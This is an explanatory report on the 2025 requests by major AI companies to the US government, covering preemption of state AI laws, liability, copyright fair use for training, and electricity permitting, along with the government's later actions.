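# What major AI companies asked the US government to deregulate in 2025

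## What the White House asked, and what counts as a request to deregulate

In 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) twice asked the public for comments on artificial intelligence policy. In February it asked what should go into a national AI plan that President Donald Trump had ordered in his first week back in office, and in September it asked which federal rules hold AI back. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic all answered the February request, and their answers give a fairly detailed public record of what they wanted from the new administration. Some of what they requested was deregulation, though people often describe all of it that way. Much of the rest was for other things, such as federal money, a friendly reading of copyright law or an act of Congress to override state AI laws.

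### The order and the two calls for comment

Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 January 2025. He set a policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write an action plan. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with the new policy. He gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

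Trump had already revoked Biden's order on 20 January through a separate order, number 14148, as the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) shows. (Trump's December order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), instead credits Order 14179 with the revocation.) When the companies wrote in March, the main federal instrument aimed specifically at AI had therefore been gone for seven weeks, and they had few federal AI rules left to oppose. The chief exception was the AI diffusion rule, a January 2025 export rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. Most of the other federal rules they complained about were general ones, such as those on building power lines or on cloud security.

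The February call was a request for information (RFI), a public call for comments that binds neither the government nor those who respond. The National Science Foundation published it for OSTP on 6 February. Its stated purpose was to identify priorities for the plan and ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hamper private AI work. Responses were due by 15 March and limited to 15 pages (OpenAI used all 15, Google 12). Permitted topics included chips, energy, copyright, procurement and export controls, so companies could ask for subsidies as well as repeals.

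NITRD, the federal computing-research office that collected the responses, lists 10,068 on its official page, *Comments Received in Response to*, after removing duplicates and off-topic submissions. The law firm Mintz (2025) had reported an earlier count of 8,755 in March. Very few responses came from companies like OpenAI. For *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), the think tank IFP used AI to sort the whole set and found that individuals had sent 9,313. About 95% of those were about copyright, and most were short and hostile. IFP selected 721 submissions from organizations as the most likely to contain substantive ideas. Among these, the developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) tended to emphasize infrastructure, global engagement and deregulation, and mostly avoided civil rights and evidence of risk. But at least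 one developer, Anthropic, warned that new systems were moving toward capabilities that could help people build biological or cyber weapons, according to the comparison of filings in Just Security.

On 23 July, a day after the 180 days ran out, the White House published the AI Action Plan. Insurance Journal's *Trump's AI Plan Urges Lighter Touch by FTC in Win for Microsoft* (2025) described it as a 23-page document with dozens of recommendations to federal agencies. These recommendations don't change any rules until an agency or Congress acts on them.

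One recommendation was that OSTP ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI. OSTP did so on 26 September, in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with a deadline of 27 October. This call was much narrower. OSTP put six questions and wanted respondents to cite the exact statute or regulation where they could. It also sorted the possible barriers into five categories:

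- rules that assume a human operator but could fit AI if agencies applied them flexibly, for instance through waivers or pilot programs;
- rules that cannot fit AI at all without a change in the law, such as a statute that requires a human decision-maker;
- rules that plausibly cover AI but leave companies guessing how;
- rules aimed directly at AI;
- organizational obstacles, such as agency staff who do not know what flexibility they already have.

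OSTP's only example of a rule aimed directly at AI was guidance that stops federal workers from using AI on their office computers. That rule is minor, which is consistent with the government having few AI-specific rules left to repeal. OSTP's request received 793 comments, according to the Federal Register site.

### What a comment can and cannot do

An answer to an RFI has almost no legal force. The National Science Foundation warned respondents that the government could not turn their answers into a binding contract. OSTP said in September that it would not respond to individual submissions. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, explained in *Public Engagement in Rulemaking* (2018) that agencies generally use an RFI while still deciding whether to act.

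Changing a regulation takes a different procedure, which the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* sets out. An agency that wants to create, amend or repeal a rule must generally publish a proposal and the legal authority for it, take comments (typically for at least 30 days), and then publish a final rule with its reasons. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) traces how courts came to require agencies to answer significant comments, a duty that the Supreme Court stated outright in 2015. A court may throw out a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection to it, whereas OSTP can ignore a letter from OpenAI without legal consequence.

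The same duty protects people who oppose deregulation. An agency that repeals a rule because Google objects to it must still respond to those who want to keep it. A company can't avoid this by filing a formal petition for a rule change. The Congressional Research Service's *Petitions for Rulemaking* notes that even when an agency grants a petition, it must follow the usual procedure and can act only within the powers Congress has given it.

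Requests to change how the government buys software can be met fairly quickly, because agencies can issue guidance and settle many matters of contracts, grants and loans without the notice-and-comment procedure. Overriding state law is much harder. In a footnote to OpenAI's March filing, the company's policy chief, Lehane (2025), conceded that doing so "will require an act of Congress."

A comment can give officials an argument or wording to use. In February every respondent had to agree that the government could reuse its text in the plan "without attribution," which makes influence hard to trace. Where the Action Plan matches a company's filing, that company or several companies may have supplied the idea, or officials may already have held it.

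### What the five companies sell

OpenAI sells subscriptions to its chatbot, ChatGPT, and access to the models behind it. Lehane put ChatGPT's users at more than 400 million in March. In the company's October answer to the second RFI, Lehane (2025) reported over 800 million a week, along with six data-center sites and nearly seven gigawatts of planned capacity. Building on that scale gives OpenAI an obvious interest in power lines and permits.

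Google sells advertising and cloud computing and builds its own models. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) reflects its cloud business, objecting that the diffusion rule put "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers." It also urged officials to consider action against "anticompetitive licensing and bundling" in government software. Google named no company, but Microsoft is the most likely target.

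Microsoft sells office software and cloud computing, and was investing more than $50 billion in American AI infrastructure in 2025. According to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, the company asked for a modern electric grid and for permits to build data centers. Meta makes its money from advertising and gives away its Llama models as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) describes Amazon and Microsoft hosting Llama on their clouds for government users. Meta accordingly asked the government to use open models wherever possible, PYMNTS reported.

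Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, largely to businesses. According to Just Security, it wanted the government to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China and to keep the AI Safety Institute. The institute, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since mid-2025. Commercial interest explains Anthropic's requests less well than it explains the other companies', though Anthropic sells no chips and so loses few sales when they become harder to export.

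Several companies with different products cited the same evidence, the R1 model that the Chinese firm DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 is open-weight and works through problems step by step before answering. Lehane judged it "at best on par with several US models" but took it as proof that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* noted that Meta also cited DeepSeek. R1 is decent evidence about the size of the lead, but it does not show that any particular American rule was eroding that lead, so each request needs its own argument that one was.

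### Five kinds of request

Reporters grouped the March filings by subject. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) found common ground on export controls, preemption of state laws, research funding, permissive copyright rules and infrastructure. Grouping the requests by what the government would have to do to grant them is more useful for judging how much deregulation the companies wanted.

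A company might ask the government to repeal, relax or waive a requirement that federal law or a federal agency imposes. OpenAI, for example, asked for a faster path through FedRAMP, the security approval that cloud software needs before federal agencies may use it. Of the five kinds of request, only this one is deregulation in the strict sense.

Preemption, or displacing state law, removes duties that states impose but leaves federal rules unchanged unless Congress adds to them. Google asked the administration to support preemption of state laws that affect frontier models.

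Some requests concerned unsettled law. When the companies wrote, the courts had not settled whether training a model on copyrighted work counts as fair use, the doctrine in US copyright law that permits some uses without the owner's consent. Meta asked for an executive order declaring that training on public data is fair use. Companies make such requests to keep the law from being settled against them. Granting one repeals nothing, though a great deal of money may depend on it. In September, OSTP similarly listed unclear law as a separate kind of barrier and suggested guidance or standards as the remedy.

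Other requests were for public money or purchasing. In October OpenAI asked OSTP to work with Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. It made this request in reply to a question about rules that hinder AI, so requests are better sorted by their content than by the RFI that prompted them. Lehane himself separated deregulation from funding, saying Washington could "step back" by streamlining regulations and "lean in" by investing.

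The last kind of request is for new or tighter federal rules. Anthropic wanted Congress to give the AI Safety Institute a statutory basis for testing models for national-security risks. OpenAI suggested extending export controls to the chips that run AI models at large scale, and Google wanted the government to mandate open data standards across its cloud systems. Google also recommended preserving the existing risk-management guidelines for AI in national security. A request like this, to keep a rule that the administration might otherwise drop, is closest to a request for a new rule.

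A single proposal can combine deregulation with subsidy. OpenAI's "AI Economic Zones," for example, would have paired exemptions from environmental review with tax incentives. By this classification, only two of the five themes Axios found involve substantially loosening federal rules: export controls and the permitting side of infrastructure.

The definitions are hardest to apply when Congress replaces binding state rules with something softer. Suppose it voided state laws on frontier models and set up a voluntary federal testing program, which is roughly what OpenAI proposed in March. One could argue that this isn't deregulation, because no federal rule disappears and the government gains a program. OSTP gave this view some support in its September notice, where it wrote that AI's benefits could not come "through complete de-regulation" and counted voluntary frameworks among the policies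 it had in mind.

This view looks weaker when you consider a company's legal duties. Before the law passes, a state can punish the company for skipping a safety report that state law requires; afterwards, nobody can. OSTP was listing types of policy and did not claim that a voluntary policy has the same effect as a binding one. Replacing a state rule already in force with a voluntary federal program is therefore deregulation in effect. The effect is smaller if the state measure is still only a bill, because companies don't yet have to comply with it. It is also smaller if Congress protects only the companies that agree to testing, because testing then becomes a condition of relief and the program is less voluntary.

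Even so, the proposal is preemption rather than deregulation in the strict sense, because the federal government would be lifting state rules, not its own. A federal agency can often relax its own rule, but this proposal needs a majority in both houses of Congress and takes a decision away from the states. If Congress made the testing compulsory, the same statute would also create a new federal rule, and a company could have more duties than before.

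## Requests for relief from state AI laws and from liability

OpenAI's first proposal in its March 2025 filing was federal preemption of state AI laws, and it offered the government something in return. Google asked directly for preemption, Meta complained about state rules, and Anthropic did not address the subject. Congress rejected preemption twice that year, and the White House has since looked for ways to get a similar result without a statute.

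### OpenAI's exchange

Under the plan Lehane set out, an AI company could choose to work with a single office in the Commerce Department, possibly a remade AI Safety Institute. The company would tell the office about the risks and abilities of its newest models and, where appropriate, provide access to the models. In return, it would receive classified intelligence on threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection for the information it handed over. It would also receive "liability protections including preemption" of state rules that focus on frontier model security.

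Preemption would be a large part of a company's incentive to accept the offer, since joining is voluntary and means letting federal testers in. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Lehane said part of the reason to join should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff."

It is less clear how much the government would gain. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI and most of the other top AI firms had already committed to such testing voluntarily under Biden, without relief from state law. The strongest argument for the trade is that a company can drop a voluntary commitment at any time, but might hesitate if it would lose legal protection.

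OpenAI's Lehane gave only one example of a burdensome state rule to preempt, California's SB 1047. That bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after OpenAI and several of California's House Democrats had opposed it.

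The request is also much narrower than the complaint that introduces it. Lehane began by offering companies relief from "781 and counting" state AI bills, but the preemption clause covers only rules about frontier model security, and only for companies that take part. It would not affect a state bill on deepfakes or automated hiring. Lehane didn't say how many of the 781 bills concerned frontier security. It was probably a small share, judging by the laws that states passed that year, which Mintz's *Meta Platforms, Inc.'s AI Policies Under Investigation* (2025) described as dealing with deepfakes, bias, surveillance and transparency. A commentary in Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), suggested that preemption could eliminate all the pending bills "instantly," but OpenAI's clause would not have done that. Even the narrow version needed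 an act of Congress, as Lehane acknowledged in a footnote.

The liability request may be broader than it looks, because Lehane never said which protections he meant besides preemption. They could be a defense against fines under a state safety law, or they could block lawsuits by people harmed by a model. According to a critique of one federal preemption proposal, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, the Supreme Court treats product liability and other civil claims as a form of state regulation, so a broadly worded ban on state regulation would leave victims with "no recourse" against developers even after catastrophic injury or death.

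OpenAI answered the second RFI in October, four weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, giving California a frontier AI law that federal preemption could override. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Lehane now explicitly tied preemption to partnership with CAISI, and moved the point that preemption would need Congress from a footnote into the main text. He also conceded some areas to the states, saying they could serve as "laboratories for democracy" on child and teen safety, AI education and workforce policy. But the request now covered state rules on frontier model "security and safety," while in March it had covered only security. This may be only a change of wording, since SB 1047 was largely a safety bill.

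In October, Lehane separately asked for the Justice Department to give companies immunity when they test their models for child-safety failures under approved protocols. This is a much smaller request, and it is easier to defend because such tests could otherwise expose the testers to prosecution.

### What the other four companies wanted

Google asked for preemption of state laws that "affect frontier AI models," which it called "properly a federal prerogative." This wording is broader than OpenAI's, since a state consumer-protection rule might affect Gemini, Google's main family of models, without being about frontier security. Google didn't make preemption conditional on testing, though elsewhere in the filing it endorsed voluntary federal evaluations. It also asked for a national approach to privacy because, it said, differing state privacy laws leave companies unsure how to comply.

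Google was more specific than OpenAI about who should be liable. It argued that when a government imposes duties for high-risk AI, each duty should fall on whoever has the most control over the step it covers. Google said developers often can't see how customers use their models, so they should supply documentation but should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users." These points appeared under Google's heading on international policy, so it was partly asking Washington to resist foreign rules, though its reasoning applies to any country.

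The control principle makes sense when a hospital buys a general-purpose model, adapts it and uses it to decide which patients to see first. It supports Google's argument less when Google runs the chatbot itself. Platformer objected that Google would escape responsibility if someone used a future Gemini to create a new pathogen. Google decides what it trains Gemini to refuse and can watch its own service for dangerous requests, so by its own test it should carry some of the responsibility. The principle therefore doesn't justify a blanket exemption for misuse. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn has proposed nearly the opposite, a bill that would place a duty of care on developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*.

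Google also asked the government to oppose disclosure mandates that would reveal trade secrets, help rivals copy products or show attackers how to bypass a model's safeguards. It preferred model cards, the short summaries of a model's abilities and limits that developers already publish. The worry about attackers is legitimate, but a law can require disclosure and still address it. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would let developers redact passages for these reasons, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office.

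Meta warned that fragmented state rules would raise compliance costs and stifle innovation, according to PYMNTS. In September 2025 it started a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums, to block state AI bills it considered badly drafted and to support friendly candidates. It planned to invest tens of millions of dollars in this effort, according to PYMNTS's *Meta to Invest 'Tens of Millions' to Combat State-Level AI Bills*. Microsoft's main requests, as PYMNTS summarized them, did not include preemption of state laws.

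Anthropic's March filing did not ask for relief from state AI laws either. Just Security named Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives, as the explicit supporters. In its July response to the Action Plan, Anthropic said it preferred a single national transparency standard but opposed stopping states from acting if the federal government failed to. It considered a ten-year moratorium on state laws too blunt, and in September it endorsed SB 53. Its disagreement with OpenAI is mostly about order. OpenAI's plan would let a company escape state law with no binding federal rule in its place, whereas Anthropic wanted the federal rule to come first.

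### The patchwork argument

The companies that complained about state laws made much the same argument. They said that states are producing many differing AI laws, that complying with all of them is expensive, and that the expense will cause the United States to lose ground to China.

OpenAI's figure of 781 refers to bills, not enacted laws. IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* traced the similar figure of nearly 800 to a tracker run by the consulting firm MultiState, and noted that not all of the bills put requirements on private companies. By August, Mintz counted only 260 state bills affecting AI, 22 of which had become law. It presumably used a stricter definition.

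Supporters of preemption can answer that one big state's law is enough to justify it. A frontier developer sells the same model everywhere, so California can in effect set terms for the whole country. Thierer, in his testimony for the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, urged Congress to keep state AI mandates from reaching beyond the state's borders. This is a better argument than the bill count, but the complaint is now that Californians are deciding for Texans. If every company follows California, it has one demanding rule to obey, not fifty conflicting ones. The frontier laws that states have passed since also look fairly alike. Representative Trahan's office calls those of California, New York and Illinois "closely related."

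NetChoice (2025), a trade group for internet companies, told OSTP that a 50-state patchwork of laws creates "impossible compliance burdens." In TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*, an analyst at the research firm Forrester warned more mildly of "50 sets of AI regulations that all look vastly different." Neither OpenAI nor Google estimated the cost of compliance when arguing for preemption. The cost would have to be very large to matter to OpenAI, which by October had announced data-center sites worth over $400 billion in investment over three years. Start-ups have a stronger complaint because legal bills take up more of their budgets, but laws on frontier AI mostly don't affect them. SB 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

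The cost argument is stronger against rules about how companies build models, because a company can show different notices to users in Denver and Dallas but can't practically train a separate model for each state. Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025), of the International Center for Law & Economics, proposed that Congress preempt state laws on the design, development, training and validation of models, using the Airline Deregulation Act as a template. States, however, tend to describe their laws in terms of AI's effects. In a December 2025 filing to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which the California Attorney General (2025) published, 22 states, including Republican-led Tennessee and Utah, and the District of Columbia opposed preemption of laws governing AI's impact "on their citizens."

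Each description fits some laws. States have a good claim to regulate how a landlord or an insurer uses AI on their residents, and a weaker claim to regulate how a company trains a model it sells nationwide. Disclosure laws like SB 53 fall in between, because a company has to write down and follow its own safety practices but the state doesn't choose them.

Lehane also argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, which gives China a benefit from "regulatory arbitrage." He is right about enforcement, particularly for open-weight models from abroad. But no state had a law like SB 1047 in force when DeepSeek released R1, his main evidence of a shrinking American lead, so state frontier laws can't have caused the lead to shrink by then. He may have been warning about future laws, since he said only that they "could" impose burdensome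 requirements. To support that warning, he would need to estimate how much a given law would slow an American lab, and he didn't.

In testimony for the same House hearing, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier made a security argument that doesn't depend on speed. He held that AI's threats to national security make frontier models a federal matter, and that the job of regulating them does not pass to the states when Congress fails to act. One can accept the first claim and doubt the second, because if a frontier model could help someone build a weapon, a long period with no binding rule is a security risk too.

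### What Congress, the White House and the states did

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium went much further than OpenAI's clause because it applied beyond frontier models and required nothing of companies in return. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it from the bill (Ropes & Gray, *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push*, 2026).

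The Action Plan, which followed about three weeks later, recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award discretionary AI funding, and limit the funding if those rules might undermine it. It also said that the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that by August OpenAI, Meta and Google were lobbying the White House and Congress to block state regulation. In November House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, as *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) described, but that attempt also failed.

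Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order, as summarized in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), told the attorney general to set up a task force that would do nothing except contest state AI laws in court. Under the order, a state can also lose part of its money from BEAD, a federal broadband program, if the administration judges its AI rules too burdensome. Trump asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would spare state laws on child safety, among other subjects. Big technology companies had welcomed a draft of the order that emerged in November, while consumer advocates and lawmakers from both parties condemned it, according to Faegre Drinker's *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws* (2025).

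An executive order cannot itself preempt state law, as TechTarget pointed out in March. Trump's order therefore works only if a judge agrees that a particular state law is invalid, or if a state backs down for fear of being sued or losing money.

Several states went ahead with AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a frontier safety law, later in December, and Illinois passed its own frontier bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Colorado, however, weakened its 2024 AI Act, which targeted discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued over the act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements."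 The federal lawsuit may have added pressure, but its effect is hard to judge because Colorado's legislature had already postponed the original law in 2025.

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, meaning that federal law displaces it even though Congress never expressly said so. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. As of late November, neither the FTC's theory nor the task force had led to a court ruling on the question.

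This leaves Congress. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that no preemption bill will pass without support from both parties. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, they introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

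The FRONTIER Act resembles the trade OpenAI proposed, except that companies' obligations would be compulsory. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, undergo annual audits and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. States could not impose new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. This limit seems meant to cover existing laws too, since Representative Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the target. Generally applicable state laws, probably including ordinary negligence law, would remain in force, and the summary lists no broader liability shield of the kind OpenAI wanted.

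The bill has not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and on 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption," under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill is being rewritten along these lines. Companies that wanted preemption so they could follow a single rule would lose most of the benefit, because California could still pass a stricter law that they would have to obey.

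## Requests on training data and electricity

Preemption depends on Congress, but judges will mostly decide the dispute over training data. The companies wanted the White House to support their reading of copyright law. Their electricity requests are closer to ordinary deregulation, because federal agencies issue some of the permits that delay power line construction and could issue them faster.

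### Why the law on training was unsettled

To train a language model, a developer copies enormous amounts of text, much of it under copyright, and adjusts the model until it predicts that text well. Copying copyrighted text normally requires the owner's permission unless it is fair use. Courts decide that case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for it. The purpose factor tends to favor a "transformative" use, roughly one that serves a new purpose and doesn't just replace the original.

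In March 2025 no federal appeals court had applied this test to AI training. Authors Alliance (2025), a nonprofit for authors who want their work shared widely, counted more than 35 lawsuits against AI companies. Some precedents favored the companies, including a 2015 appeals ruling that let Google scan millions of books for a search tool. But in February a federal judge in Delaware had ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that trained a legal search tool on material from Thomson Reuters. TechSpot's *OpenAI seeks Trump administration help AI fair use* described this as a ruling that AI training was not fair use. Ross's tool competed directly with Thomson Reuters and did not generate text, so the ruling was a weak guide to how courts would treat ChatGPT.

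Publishers suing OpenAI now assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Statutory damages normally start at $750 for each infringed work that the owner registered in time. If all 10.8 million qualified, which is unlikely, the minimum would be about $8 billion.

### OpenAI's "freedom to learn"

In OpenAI's March filing, Lehane argued that training is transformative because models extract patterns from works and don't reproduce them. He said Chinese developers will use copyrighted data whatever the law says, so without fair use American developers would fall behind and "the race for AI is effectively over."

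In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco accepted the claim that training is transformative, within days of each other. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. IAPP's *Fair use or free ride* noted that Anthropic agreed to settle that August. The settlement was for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but largely because the authors suing it had produced too little evidence of harm. He thought that large numbers of machine-written books could often dilute the market for human-written ones enough to defeat a fair use defense. His opinion treats market harm as a question of evidence. Lehane had asserted that OpenAI's training does not erode the commercial value of the works it uses, but he offered no evidence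 for this.

Lehane is probably right that Chinese labs will train on whatever data they can get. But he wrote that China "already likely has access to all the same data," so by his account American labs risked losing parity rather than failing to catch up.

His argument about what would happen without fair use is weaker, because companies can buy licenses. More than 400 film and music figures, including Ben Stiller and Paul McCartney, made this point in a March 2025 open letter to the White House, part of the Hollywood response that PYMNTS's *AI Regulations* covered. They asked why AI companies shouldn't negotiate for material as other industries do. The Copyright Alliance (2025), which speaks for rights holders, added that generative models often produce substitutes for the works they were trained on. OpenAI had already signed licenses with the Associated Press and News Corp, among others.

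Licensing works much less well for the rest of the web. In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, the law professor Sag (2025) argued that it could not replace fair use for models trained on some 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). Nobody can identify, let alone pay, the owner of every forum post. A middle course is to permit training but let owners opt out, as the European Union does. Lehane objected that opt-outs make the supply of data unpredictable, particularly for newer companies with small budgets. That worry is fair for start-ups but less convincing for OpenAI. Anthropic's settlement paid for past piracy and was not a license fee, but it gives some sense of scale, since it equals less than half a percent of OpenAI's planned data-center investment.

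The conclusion that America would lose the race follows only if companies that lost fair use would also lose all the data. They seem more likely to pay for some of it and drop some of it. In The Daily Upside's *Big Tech Wants to Settle the Fair Use AI Question*, one AI executive said that American companies still led in algorithms and computing power, though he also thought that looser copyright rules gave other countries a "compounding advantage." The law was also unsettled while American labs built the lead that Lehane described. Sag's warning that training might move abroad is more modest and easier to believe, because Japan and Singapore already have laws that favor it.

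After such an alarming argument, the requests were mild. Lehane asked the government to:

- shape international talks on copyright and keep other countries from imposing their rules on American AI firms;
- assess how much data American firms can get and whether other countries restrict it;
- open up more data that the government holds or supports;
- monitor domestic debates and lawsuits, "weighing in where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk."

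None of these is a new statute, which is odd because Lehane had complained that the United States is among the democracies that "do not clearly protect AI training by statute." OpenAI may have feared that a copyright bill in Congress could end up requiring licenses.

### What the others asked for on data

Google asked for "balanced copyright rules," meaning fair use and exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text. It said these let developers avoid long and unpredictable negotiations with data owners, which implies that such negotiations are possible. Google also wanted privacy law to exempt publicly available information, and a federal privacy framework to treat public and anonymous data differently from data that identifies people. This could weaken companies' privacy duties, since people's names and photographs can be public without their having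 agreed to let companies train models on them. On patents, Google asked the Patent Office to keep open a procedure for challenging patents granted by mistake.

Meta made the boldest of the copyright requests when it proposed an executive order on fair use, which Platformer stressed would be unilateral. The order would have achieved less than it might appear, because a president can tell agencies what position to take, but judges decide what the Copyright Act means.

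Microsoft asked for access to government and other publicly funded data, according to PYMNTS's summary of its filing. In May 2025, its president told a Senate committee that the federal government was one of the largest untapped sources of good data (Smith, 2025, *Winning the AI Race*). The rest of the filing was mostly about spending and new protections. According to Axios and PYMNTS, it supported worker training, laws against deepfake fraud, the federal standards agency NIST, and the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers shared computing power. Faster permits were the only clear request for deregulation in either summary.

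Anthropic (2025) made no copyright request in its own filing, but it belonged to AI Progress (2025), a coalition that filed separately and also included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The coalition asked officials to affirm that training on publicly available works is fair use. It also asked them to reject statutory licensing, under which the law would set the terms for using works, because it would require royalties on billions of works, many of them anonymous or unclaimed. Finally, it asked for a ban on government efforts to make companies disclose their datasets. All five companies therefore backed a strong copyright request through the coalition, though only three made one under their own names.

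### What the government did about copyright

Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that the plan did not address training on copyrighted works, despite calls from developers. In a speech the day the plan was released, Trump said that companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book a model learns from. Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025) reports that officials then told reporters that courts should decide the matter.

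The Copyright Office had already taken a more cautious view in a May 2025 report. It wrote that fair use depends on the facts of each case, including where the developer got the works and whether licenses were available. It thought some research uses would qualify, but copying pirated works to produce competing content probably would not. Shortly afterwards, Trump tried to remove the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter. She sued, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court let her stay in office while the case continues (Lowenstein Sandler, *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, 2026).

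In March 2026 the White House said in a policy framework that it believes training AI on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law. It still left the question to the courts, according to Pinsent Masons' *Training AI on copyrighted content is not infringing, says Trump administration*. The White House also suggested that Congress consider making it easier for copyright owners to negotiate licenses collectively, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Trump's copyright deal* (2026) emphasized.

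The United States (2026) filed a statement in the New York litigation against OpenAI on 1 September 2026, almost eighteen months after the company asked the government to weigh in. It cited its interest in a "robust and competitive" AI industry. The Justice Department argued that judges should consider training separately from what a model later produces, and that training on its own is highly transformative. IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) reported that the department also called the reasoning on market harm in *Kadrey* "deeply flawed." In the department's view, a new book harms the market for an old one for copyright purposes only if it copies or replaces the old book's protected expression.

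Market harm is probably the central issue in the dispute. The government's position fits the ordinary rule that a novelist can't sue a rival for learning from her books and then outselling her. The counterargument is that the statute requires courts to consider the effect on a work's market and value, and that no human reader can produce millions of rival books. The statement doesn't bind the court, and a judge who accepted all of it could still hold a company liable for pirating its training data or for a chatbot that reproduces articles.

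In September, Microsoft asked the same court to rule that its own training was fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. News organizations filed their opposition in October. The parties were still waiting for a ruling as of early November, Rijo reported. Google faces a similar case.

### Electricity

Google called a potential lack of new energy supply "the core constraint" on building AI infrastructure in the near term. Anthropic projected that by 2027 training a single frontier model would draw about five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. It proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by 2027. In October, OpenAI's Lehane proposed a target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity every year for the whole country, not just for AI.

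Lehane compared the 51 gigawatts of capacity that the United States added in 2024 with China's 429. His target would nearly double the American pace but would still be less than a quarter of China's. Anthropic's 50 gigawatts would roughly match everything the United States added in 2024. These figures are a poor measure of which country can power more AI, because China has about four times as many people and a huge industrial sector to supply. Much of its new capacity is also solar and wind, which produce well below their maximum output most of the time.

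Most of the energy requests combined looser rules with public money:

| Who asked | Faster permits or looser rules | Public money or backing |
|---|---|---|
| Google, March | Transmission and permitting reform | Federal and state help to reduce the risk of energy investments |
| Anthropic, March | Faster reviews with enforced deadlines; quicker approval of power lines | Existing federal funds for energy projects; use of federal land |
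| Lehane for OpenAI, March | Exclusions from environmental review | Tax credits, loans and government purchase guarantees |
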